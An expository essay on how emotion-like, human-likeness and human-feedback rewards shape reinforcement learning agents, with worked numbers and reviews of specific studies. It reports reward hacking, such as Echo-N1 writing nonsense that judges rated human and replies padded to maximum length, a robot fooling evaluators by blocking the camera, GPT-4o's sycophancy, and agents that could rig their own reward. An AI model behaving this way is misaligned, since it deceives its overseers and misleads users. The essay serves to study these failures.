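Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, give a similar account of people. They argue that avoiding a feared situation can't strengthen a mistaken belief, but it slows the belief's loss. One patient avoided coffee shops because she thought everyone there was well dressed and would mock her clothes. In therapy she stood outside one for an hour and noted what people wore. Most were dressed casually, which gave her the courage to go in. She could learn this without going in because she had a model of why going in would be bad. A basic Q-learning agent updates only the value of the action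 it has just taken, so it would have to go in to learn that doing so is safe.

Human avoidance can also outlast fear. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people learned to click a button to avoid something unpleasant. The researchers took the button away until participants' ratings of danger and skin responses had fallen, then gave it back. Many started clicking again, although those measures of fear stayed low. Clicking took almost no effort, so they had little reason to stop. By contrast, a retrained agent had something to gain by giving up Prasad's detour.

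Exposure would work much less well on the other fear rewards, because they could keep penalizing the agent after the danger had gone. McDuff and Kapoor's network bases its output on how a scene looks. If someone padded the maze walls, the car would still lose as much reward for driving close to them, and avoiding them could remain the best policy under that reward.

Lipton and colleagues' fear model keeps learning, but its danger buffer retains old entries after a danger has passed. Suppose a doorway that is now safe makes up a tenth of the danger buffer and a hundredth of the safe buffer. Because training draws equally on both, an accurate fear model still rates the doorway's danger at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. The rating falls to a half only when the doorway is as common in the safe buffer as in the danger buffer, and the penalty discourages the visits that would add those safe entries.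 This follows from the two teams' designs, but neither team tested it by removing a danger. A designer who expects dangers to pass would need to let old entries expire, which could bring back the forgetting that the buffer was meant to prevent.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

A curious agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict. In the version that Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, attributes to Pathak and colleagues, the agent trains a model f to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its bonus is proportional to the squared error:

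bonus = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

This improves on the opening section's fixed reward for changes, which kept an agent opening and shutting a door forever. A door that responds to the agent soon becomes predictable, so the prediction error falls to zero and the agent moves on.

A curiosity bonus equal to the squared prediction error fails when the change is random. Suppose the grid has a lamp that is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching the lamp forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, while food three steps away is worth 0.73, so the best policy is to watch the lamp. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a curious agent that keeps watching a screen full of static. A person might also look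 at a flickering lamp, but would soon get bored.

One way to avoid this is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets reward from a new door while it is learning how the door works, but none on average from the lamp, because its predictions of the lamp never improve. Improvement is hard to measure, though, when the errors are noisy.

Another method, Burda and colleagues' random network distillation, rewards the agent for unfamiliar states, whether or not it could have predicted them. A lamp with two settings soon becomes familiar, but a screen of static does not, because it can keep producing patterns the agent has never seen, as the animated flowers did for the Pokémon agent.

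A curiosity bonus doesn't distinguish between an unfamiliar safe square and an unfamiliar deadly one. Prasad used one such bonus, random network distillation, as a control on a grid where the agent had to find a gap in a wall of lava. Ordinary agents succeeded every time, but agents with the bonus succeeded in only 6 percent of cases because their exploration led them into the lava. On the grid with two goals, the agents with the bonus always chose the risky one.

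Prasad's attempt to imitate compulsive checking suggests a simpler way to fix some loops. He gave agents a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. They ignored a small bonus, but with a larger one they never left. He then halved the bonus on each visit within an episode, so the total could never exceed twice the first bonus. The agents made a limited number of checks, with more checks when the initial bonus was larger. The same halving would make the lamp less attractive, provided the program could recognise that it was the same lamp.

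### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

The opposite approach rewards an agent for staying where events are predictable. If p(s) is the probability the agent gives to a state, based on what it has seen before, then

reward = log p(s)

An expected state gives a reward near 0, and an unexpected one gives a large negative reward. The random lamp now gives the agent a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69, on every step. A dark corner where nothing happens gives a reward of 0, so with no other reward the agent should go there and stay. This is the dark-room problem, which Tiwari mentions as an objection to theories that explain living things as minimising surprise.

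A large enough task reward can draw the agent out. Suppose the food is three steps away and every step passes the lamp. The surprise penalties on the way add up to 0.69 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.88, while the discounted reward for the food is only 0.73. The agent will leave its corner only if the designer multiplies the surprise term by less than about 0.39. Tiwari describes a different answer, that organisms also try to resolve uncertainty and so accept some surprise now to have less later.

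Surprise minimisation looks more human when the disturbance comes to the agent. If a door is banging in the wind nearby, the agent may learn to shut it, as a person would. But the formula gives the same reward for any way of removing the banging from the agent's observations, so the agent might instead walk away or turn its camera to a blank wall. The designer would need to add another reward to favour shutting the door. These behaviours follow from the formulas, which don't show how often trained agents would end up in dark corners.

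### Emotions that leave the reward alone

Tiwari's own proposal uses emotion-like signals to adjust how the agent learns, without adding them to the reward. "Stress" builds up when outcomes are worse than expected and raises the learning rate. "Curiosity", a running average of prediction error, controls how randomly the agent acts, and "confidence" limits how far its policy can change in one update. The agent gets no reward for standing in front of a noisy screen, so it should not get stuck there in the same way.

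The evidence for this is weak. In the main test, an agent balanced a pole on a cart for 500 episodes, and then gravity roughly tripled and the pole's mass doubled. Tiwari's agent recovered in 45 episodes and the ordinary agent never did. But a schedule had cut the ordinary agent's learning rate to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed, while stress raised the learning rate of Tiwari's agent to 0.0018, 180 times as high. An ordinary agent with a constant learning rate might have recovered too, but Tiwari reports no such comparison. He also gives a third agent's recovery time as more than 800 episodes, although the 1,000-episode run had only 500 episodes left after the change.

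The stress signal also stayed high after the agent recovered. It was 3.5 during the crisis and about 4.0 afterward, which kept the learning rate near its maximum. Tiwari interprets this as a sign that the new conditions were harder to predict, but it also makes the signal a poor guide to when the crisis is over.

Tiwari's account of curiosity contradicts itself. His formula makes the agent act more randomly when prediction error falls, as if bored, but he attributes its success in a maze to acting less randomly when the error fell. He also describes a third test, in which the rewards for two keys swap, but gives no result for it. So far, this is a proposal with some small trials, each averaged over five runs.

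*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) proposes showing human teachers a signal that an agent has just learned something, because people who watch an agent fail often conclude that it isn't learning at all. The signal is the average size of the agent's recent prediction errors, regardless of whether the surprises were good or bad. In simulations with a cleaning robot, it rose at rewards and accidents and faded as the robot mastered the task, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it helps teachers. The signal plays no part in the robot's learning, so the robot gains nothing by producing it. If someone added it to the reward, breaking a vase would earn a bonus until the robot learned to expect the penalty.

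## What happens when an agent is rewarded for resembling people?

Designers of pain, fear and curiosity rewards copied a human motive and let the behaviour follow from it. A human-likeness reward instead rewards the agent directly for behaving as people do. Its designers don't need to know why people act as they do, but they must measure resemblance, and the agent learns to score well on that measure. In the clearest case, a language model rewarded for sounding human began writing overwrought nonsense, which another language model classified as human-written with high confidence.

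### Staying close to what people did

A designer can estimate from recordings how often people take each action in each state, and compare that with the agent's policy. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) used this comparison to discourage behaviour that a designer may forget to penalise, such as robbing a pharmacy to get a drug. They assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so easily collected recordings of people jogging or wandering about would be enough.

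Let A(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in its current state, and H(a) the probability that people do. Wu and Lin measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = sum over all actions of A(a) × ln[A(a) / H(a)]

D is zero when the agent's policy matches people's. The agent loses a multiple of D for taking an action that people almost never take and that it favours more than they do. It gains a multiple of D for taking an action that people strongly favour and that it favours less than they do. All other actions leave the task reward unchanged. The shaping term isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best, as Wu and Lin intend.

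The researchers tested the shaping method on three small problems. In one, a robot crossed a 10×10 room to fetch milk, earning 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. The room also held 16 babies, five of them crying, but the task reward didn't depend on them. With shaping, the robot learned to go round the quiet babies and stop for the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated people it was learning from, because it could plan a whole route. The room has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so some of this good behaviour probably didn't reduce the robot's task reward.

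In the other two problems, the agent drove a car. In one, shaping taught it to avoid injured cats, and in the other, to rescue lost elderly people, where driving through a person's position counted as a rescue. Collisions hardly changed in either problem.

The car learned opposite lessons because Wu and Lin gave it opposite data. They had generated all the "human" behaviour from rules, such as avoiding cats first and collisions second, with some randomness added. The experiments therefore show that shaping can pass on a rule hidden in the data, but not that recordings of real people contain the right rules. The method also penalises rare actions even when they aren't wrong. If hardly anyone in the recordings enters a shop's cold store, a robot sent there for milk loses reward for going in.

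### Rules for natural movement

Designers can also define unnatural movement and penalise it. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. Fujii and colleagues (2013) penalised game-playing agents for actions identified as non-human, and Ho and colleagues (2024) penalised spinning and shaking in 3D games. The makers of a StarCraft agent used a rule outside the reward, delaying its actions so that it couldn't play at superhuman speed.

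Guo and colleagues consider the penalties effective but laborious, because somebody has to anticipate each of the many kinds of unnatural behaviour. A penalty for spinning removes only the spinning, so an agent that gains something by turning might rock from side to side instead. Guo and colleagues also mention jerky motion and odd navigation, and for navigation they cite a 2023 study by Milani and colleagues of how people judge human-like navigation in video games.

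### A judge that took nonsense for feeling

A classifier needs no such list. The designer shows it the agent's behaviour, and it decides whether a person or a machine produced it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used one to train a language model as an AI companion for everyday conversation:

reward = 1 if the judge rates "human" more probable than "machine", otherwise 0

Zhang and colleagues first used leading general-purpose language models as judges. They prompted the judges to look for signs of machine writing, including fragmented expressions and exaggerated emotion. They report severe reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while the model being trained kept writing strange text that the judge wrongly rated highly.

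One such text, reprinted in translation, begins with "Secular morality?" written twice, tells the reader that they are free, loved, brave and fearless, and ends "you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you." Gemini 2.5 Pro classed it as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. The prompt had listed the repetition and fragments as warning signs, but the model attributed them to a writer whose emotions were too strong to put into words, and treated the loss of control as evidence of authenticity.

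This looks like a changed optimum. If the judge reliably accepts such text, a model that writes nothing else earns the maximum reward. How far quality fell is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues describe the divergence only in words, without plotting this reward against an independent measure of quality or reporting what share of the model's replies had gone wrong.

### The most accurate judge was a bad reward

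Zhang and colleagues then trained two judges of their own. One saw only the reply, while the other also saw the conversation before it. They tested these and the general-purpose models on ordinary examples and on a set of "hard negatives", which they had collected from the earlier hacked outputs:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on hacked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
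| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

When Zhang and colleagues used the judge that was given only the reply as a reward, it brought back severe reward hacking, even though these figures favored that judge. The model learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. A stock reply such as "haha, no way" sounds human whatever the other person has just said, so a judge that isn't given the question will reward it every time.

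The team calls the other judge the only viable option for training, although it accepted more than two-thirds of the hacked outputs. The test may have put this judge at a disadvantage, because the paper's example is a single passage with no surrounding conversation. Even so, the result gives little reason to think the original exploit no longer works, since the model may simply not have found it again.

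To train the second judge, Zhang and colleagues took human conversations and replaced the last reply with one written by a language model. They also swapped the final user messages of two conversations and left the replies in place, so that the judge had to consider whether a reply fitted the conversation. A mismatched reply may still have been written by a person, so a judge that learns to reject it is no longer deciding only whether a person wrote the text. To the extent that the repair worked, it did so by rewarding coherence as well as resemblance to people.

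The same thing happened with Echo-N1's other reward, for empathy. Zhang and colleagues compared a judge that reasons in words before choosing the better of two replies with WorldPM, a model that gives each reply a numerical score. WorldPM was more accurate on prepared examples, at 98 percent against 93.3, but when used as a reward it led the policy to write longer and longer replies until they hit the maximum length. WorldPM had learned to favour length itself because the preferred answers in its training data were usually longer.

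Two changes delayed the hacking but did not eliminate it. Scoring each reply against a fixed reference answer moved its start from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous score with a win or loss meant that a reply already good enough to win gained nothing from more padding. The reasoning judge showed no such collapse, but it already used both changes, so its reasoning may not be the only reason.

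In both comparisons, the judge that did better on the test did worse as a reward. A test set contains existing text, whereas a model in training keeps producing new text and repeats whatever scores well. The model can raise its score by exploiting just one kind of mistake that the judge makes reliably, and a test can miss that mistake entirely.

### Did the model become more human?

Zhang and colleagues used only the human-likeness score from CharacterEval, a public benchmark. The original model scored 2.85. It scored 3.08 after being trained to imitate a mixture of conversations and general material, and 3.12 after reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the reward, despite the problems it caused, added at most 0.04.

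The finished model also scored lower than the original on the team's own test of basic conversational skills, such as remembering what the user said and keeping track of who is speaking. Its score fell from 45 percent to 29 percent after imitation training, then recovered to 35 percent. The team attributes the drop to the imitation data, which was mostly role-play, so the drop isn't evidence of reward hacking.

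Other results look better. A panel of four language models scored the original model 13.7 out of 30 for natural language and Echo-N1 21.7. But the panel included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had taken the passage about secular morality for a person's writing, and two of the other three members were older GPT and Claude models, whose successors had also judged human-likeness poorly. The panel may be harder to fool, because it was given whole conversations and a different prompt that penalised flowery language, but only human readers could confirm that Echo-N1 sounds more human than the original model.

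### Letting the agent use only human movements

Guo and colleagues' method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), limits what the agent can do, without using a judge or changing the reward. It cuts recordings of people into short sequences, typically of nine actions, and trains a network to represent them with a small set of codes. The agent picks a code, and the network turns that code and the current state into the next nine actions. The agent learns which codes earn the most task reward, but can move only in ways the network has learned from people.

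The MAQ experiments used a simulated robot hand and four tasks, each with 25 human demonstrations: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball. Without MAQ, one agent opened the door on 96 percent of attempts by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. It never gripped the handle, and the task reward gave it no reason to. An agent trained with the same learning algorithm and MAQ gripped the handle, turned it and pulled.

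Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, added a second layer of finer codes and called the result HiMAQ. Both teams used three learning algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD, with these average success rates over the four tasks:

| Learning algorithm | Unrestricted | MAQ | HiMAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
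| SAC | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| RLPD | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The restriction helped the two algorithms that had been doing badly, probably because they had far fewer movements to search through. RLPD, the strongest of the three, lost almost a quarter of its successes under MAQ and about a tenth under HiMAQ. All of the loss under HiMAQ came from hammering, where RLPD fell from a perfect score to 0.62. On the other three tasks it did as well as before or slightly better.

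IQL succeeded at hammering 87 percent of the time with the same HiMAQ settings, so human-like movements can do much better than RLPD's 62 percent. Most of RLPD's drop in success therefore looks like a learning failure.

Another of Luqman and colleagues' experiments supports this. HiMAQ's agent chooses among 64 fine codes, but each leads to one of 16 coarse codes, and the network uses only the coarse code to produce movement. When the agent chose directly among the 16 coarse codes, it had at least as many movements available, yet its average success dropped from 0.61 to 0.51. The fine codes can't have added any movements, so they must have made learning easier.

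### Can people tell the difference?

Guo and colleagues showed 19 evaluators pairs of videos, one of a person's demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which showed the person. An agent indistinguishable from a person would fool them half the time. MAQ with RLPD fooled them 39 percent of the time, against 24 percent for RLPD alone. Each agent appeared in only 76 comparisons, so chance could easily move either figure by ten points.

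In a second test, evaluators watched two videos, each showing a person or an agent, and chose the more human-like one. MAQ with RLPD won 71 percent of its comparisons and the human demonstrations won 74 percent, which Guo and colleagues describe as comparable. But these percentages depend on the opponents, most of which were much less convincing agents. When Luqman and colleagues ran a similar test with only people, MAQ agents and HiMAQ agents, MAQ with RLPD won 48 percent and people won 71 percent.

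HiMAQ with RLPD did best of the agents in that second study. It won 54 percent of the ranking comparisons and fooled the 22 evaluators 43 percent of the time when paired with a person, compared with 37 percent for MAQ. Each agent had about 53 comparisons, so that gap is about three answers. Luqman and colleagues also drew each agent's clips from its best five runs out of 25, ranked by success and human-likeness. That keeps the comparison between agents fair, but a typical run would probably fool fewer people.

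### What the restriction leaves open

MAQ and HiMAQ avoid Echo-N1's problem because they don't reward the agent for convincing a judge, so training doesn't push it to exploit the judge's mistakes. But the task reward can still be wrong, and an agent can exploit it using human-like movements. The robot arm that turned a Lego brick upside down instead of stacking it could have done so with movements copied from a person, since people turn bricks over too.

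The resemblance is also limited to individual nine-action sequences. A network trained on human demonstrations generates each sequence, but the agent combines them to earn task reward and can do so in an order no person would choose. There is also no check that the network's output remains human-like in states far from any demonstration.

Committing to nine actions at once has another drawback. The agent gets no new observations until it has finished them, so if someone moves the ball after the second action, the hand carries on towards the old position for seven more. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between smooth human-style motion and quick reactions. In their tests, where nobody moved the ball, longer sequences did better on both measures, with RLPD's success rising from 0.25 with single actions to 0.52 with nine.

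### Which people should the agent resemble?

When people act differently in the same state, Wu and Lin's estimate of human policy turns a small majority into near unanimity. With their settings, each additional recording of an action multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Suppose 18 people meet an obstacle, and ten go left around it and eight go right. The odds favour left by 19², or 361 to 1. The estimate therefore gives going right a probability of 0.3 percent, and an agent may lose reward for going right even though eight of the 18 people did. The formula comes from earlier work that assumed each state has exactly one correct action, which is false of most things people do.

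A classifier can accept both left and right, but it too learns from particular people. Zhang and colleagues paired annotators to chat with each other for four or five days, then had curators correct their typing errors and remove their verbal tics. Curators also rewrote robotic-sounding phrases in the machine-written conversations. If the classifier learned from these edited versions, as the paper suggests, its "human" examples were the tidied conversations of one group of annotators, and people had edited some of its "machine" examples.

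Zhang and colleagues argue that no average preference can guide an AI companion, because a reply that one user finds warm may seem intrusive to another. The same user may ask for enthusiasm and then want calm, practical help during a stressful week. Their empathy judge therefore infers a profile of the user before choosing, but their human-likeness judge applies one standard to everybody.

Real people sometimes fail tests of human-likeness. In the robot hand tests, one evaluator classed a human demonstration as non-human because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. The demonstrators controlled the simulated hand remotely, which made their movements jerky. An agent that stays close to those recordings will learn to overshoot, but one rewarded for convincing the evaluators would learn not to. Both would be human-like by some measure, and the designer has to choose between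 them.

### What recordings leave out

Recordings also pose a problem for a designer who wants an agent to respond to change as people would, because they show only what people did before the change. Suppose people have walked to the food in the north-east corner of the grid so often that the estimated human policy gives a step west a probability of only 0.001. The food then moves and is now three steps to the west. For an agent certain to go west, D is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9. If the designer multiplies D by 0.1, each step west reduces the reward by 0.69. The three steps subtract a total of 0.69 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.87, while the meal adds only 0.73.

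Under this reward, the agent scores higher by continuing to walk to the empty corner, which matches the recordings perfectly. Real people would have given up on that corner after a visit or two, so a reward meant to make the agent human-like has changed the optimal behaviour and now penalises the agent for responding as people would.

Wu and Lin anticipated part of this problem and suggested keeping a queue of recent human choices for each state, so that the estimate follows people's behaviour as norms change. They didn't test the idea, and it requires someone to keep recording people after the change. If the queue holds 100 steps east, people must take dozens of steps west before the estimate switches to west, and until then the agent loses reward for going west as people now do.

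## What goes wrong when the reward is taken from human judgements?

Live human judgement is an attractive source of reward because a person watching the agent can react as soon as the world changes, whereas recordings of people go out of date. But people don't give praise in the way a reinforcement learning agent uses it. In one experiment, almost everyone who trained a simulated dog to walk to a house gave feedback that would have rewarded the dog for walking in circles.

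### Praise for every step

The best-known early system for training an agent by hand is TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009). *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a set-up in which a person watches the agent's state and action and returns a number. TAMER learns to predict that number for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER doesn't add up the praise the agent might get later, so its discount factor is in effect 0. Instead, the trainer looks ahead and praises a step because of where it leads.

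Most reinforcement learning agents add up later rewards. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked whether people's feedback would work for such an agent. They drew a yard of nine tiles with a house in the top right corner. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden. The 39 participants had to teach dogs to reach the house by the path. Each participant saw 24 dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move, and gave feedback on each step using a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

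Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback for a six-step loop: three correct steps along the path, two steps through the garden, and one step out of the garden to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. In their fuller report, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), they also worked out the best policy under each person's feedback. With a discount factor of 0.99, that policy ran in a loop for 38 of the 39.

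Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for every correct step and for leaving the garden, −0.5 for each step into or within the garden, and 1 at the house. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the house gives a discounted return of about 2.5, while circling forever gives about 17. The optimal behaviour has changed from going to the house to circling forever, so the dog never goes in. A TAMER agent avoids this problem only because it ignores everything after the next signal.

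When asked, 35 of the 39 participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so the loops did not arise simply because people overlooked how the dog would feel. The mixture of words and treats did not explain the loops either. In a follow-up, one group of 40 used a scale with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 used only scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

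To test whether trainers stop giving too much praise once the dog has learned, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight days. The dog's improvement was scripted, but the participants believed they were causing it. When the dog walked the loop after two perfect days, people still gave it a total of +0.67 on average. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days first, and their total for the loop was not distinguishable from zero. People do reduce their praise as a learner improves, but slowly enough that a dog that maximised praise might have started circling long before its seventh perfect day.

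These results come from online volunteers who used a slider and gave up nothing by handing out treats. An owner with a limited supply of biscuits might give fewer. Still, the loops appeared in nearly everyone's feedback, which is much better evidence than an anecdote about one agent.

### A comment, not a payment

Ho and colleagues conclude that the trainers weren't making a mistake. They were using praise to tell the dog that a step was right, and people don't expect a listener to add up such remarks and seek more. A learner that takes praise this way uses the feedback so far to infer which behaviour the trainer is trying to teach, so it can learn the path even from feedback that gives a net positive reward for going round in a loop.

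Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built algorithms on this idea. Their algorithms interpret feedback using the trainer's habits as well as the behaviour being taught, because some trainers' silence is also a signal.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses a related idea. It starts from a standard design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic works out whether each step went better or worse than expected. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains that COACH replaces the critic's signal with the person's. Praise makes the action more likely and scolding makes it less likely, in proportion to the signal. The agent never searches for the route that collects the most praise, so it isn't drawn to a loop of actions by the total praise the loop would earn.

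The mathematical quantity behind this is the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would get on average by following its current policy. If an agent that still wanders can expect 0.6 from some square, and the right step there is worth 0.8, the step's advantage is 0.2. Once the agent always takes that step, its average is also 0.8, and the advantage is 0. Praise that fades as the learner improves behaves roughly like this. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people's feedback did depend on how the agent was behaving. They showed that COACH, given such feedback, settles on a policy that no small change would improve, and they used it to teach a wheeled robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that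 learn from raw images in Minecraft.

But people's praise isn't quite an advantage. After seven perfect days, Ho and colleagues' participants were still giving about 0.4 for a correct step on the path, where an advantage would have been 0. This does no obvious harm to COACH, because the extra praise goes to the right action. A worse problem is that 16 of the 39 people in the first experiment tended to reward a dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. COACH would make those backward steps more likely, and a learner that treats praise as a sign of correctness would count them as correct.

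COACH can also learn a worse policy than necessary. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen with any of three types of trainer feedback: whether an action is right, its immediate reward, or its advantage. The paper proves that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three, but the proof doesn't cover trainers whose feedback fits none of them.

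### What the evaluators could see

People can't judge every step of a training run that lasts millions of steps. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that needs far fewer judgements. People choose between short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model is fitted to their choices. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, as the language models in the opening section do. If the scores for one clip add up to 1 more than the scores for the other, the model predicts that people will pick that clip 73 percent of the time.

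A simulated robot trained on human judgements was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera instead. The evaluators saw the scene from only one angle, so the robot appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI described the episode in a blog post without saying how often it happened, so it is an anecdote, like most of the famous cases.

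The classifier that took nonsense for human writing made a mistake that a human reader would have noticed. In the robot's case, the reward model may have predicted human approval well, and a more accurate model of the same evaluators would have rewarded the same trick. The robot could find the trick without any concept of a camera or of deception, by trying a position that scored well and then repeating it. The white lines worked because they gave people better information, but they dealt with only one trick, in a scene simple enough for somebody to spot it.

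Users of a chatbot often have even less information to judge by than those evaluators. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because it was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

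OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The company had changed several things at once, offered its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour remains unknown. There is better evidence for the general mechanism. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences can therefore reward flattery.

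### When a step towards the goal pays like the goal

Even if evaluators see everything and choose sensibly, the reward learned from their choices can be badly wrong. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but care about her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to show that a choice reflects both what a person wants and what she expects to follow from it. A reward model that ignores the difference will reward the means as well as the end.

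If people value being halfway through a job, an agent rewarded for being halfway through might go about the job as people do. Marklund and colleagues test this hope with a three-state example.

The agent is usually in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an *instrumental state*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the *goal*, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy is to always try to move on, and the worst is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, receiving −1 on every step forever.

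Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, of which 100 are waiting, and the right policy earns

(100 − 1) / 102 ≈ 0.97 per step

Suppose the reward model makes one error and gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Staying there yields 5 per step, while moving on yields an average of (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the worst one under the true reward. The goal's reward is still twenty times that of the instrumental state, but the agent can collect the smaller reward on every step and can reach the goal only rarely.

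The damage depends on how often the agent can get back. If ε is 0.1, a round takes only 12 steps and moving on earns 105/12 = 8.75 per step, so the agent does the job properly despite the same error. In general, a bonus of M/20 traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem concerns a more systematic error. They define the *value* of a state as the future reward that a person would expect from it under the best policy, measured relative to the average. With the numbers above, the instrumental state is worth 97 more than the common state, because the goal is one step away. They then mix reward and value:

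learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β measures how much the reward model confuses means with ends. According to the theorem, however small β is, there are environments of this kind, with M large enough and ε small enough, in which the best policy under the learned reward is the worst possible one. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, the proof's condition is met once β is just over 2 percent. At 3 percent, staying in the instrumental state earns 1.94 per step, compared with 1.00 for moving on.

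The standard method for learning from comparisons can produce a far higher β than that. Suppose people choose between single steps by considering where each step leads, while the method assumes that they consider only immediate reward. In the longer version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward is then the value itself, so β is 1. Under that reward, the agent gets stuck in the three-state example at ε = 0.01 whenever M is above about 1.01. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this, because the reward model already predicts people's choices without error and scores the goal above the instrumental state, as people do.

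Comparing longer clips should help somewhat, since a person can then see the agent sitting still. Marklund and colleagues say the method would still learn a blend of reward and value, leading to severe misalignment, but their theorem about learned rewards covers only single steps. They also doubt that real reward models blend reward and value as neatly as their formula does. They expect two warning signs to carry over: a high reward that the agent can't collect often, and a state with high value and low reward that is easy to stay in.

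In a 2018 experiment, an agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward model trained on human judgements. It had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ended the game and all further reward. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which is consistent with it staying there to keep collecting reward, although this is one agent in one game.

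Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from their transcripts would probably favour the one-minute exercise. Because a cured patient stops coming, the AI could get the most reward by repeating that exercise forever. No one has trained such a system, and a provider who noticed the problem would fix it, but the same reward might then favour another intermediate step.

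Designers can safely use the value of a state as a potential, as described earlier, provided they don't give that value as a reward on every step. Using the best policy's advantage as the reward is also safe, because no action then earns more than 0, so an agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that advantage.

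### An agent that chooses whom to ask

An agent that acts while its reward is still being learned from human judgements may be able to influence later judgements. In Ho and colleagues' study, trainers praised the dog less as it improved. If they praised it more again after a relapse, a dog that planned several weeks ahead could gain by relapsing.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent has this kind of influence. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the answer. Being a banker is the easier way to earn reward. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *uninfluenceable*. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child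 can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. That process is *riggable*, because the agent can push the result towards the reward it finds easier to earn.

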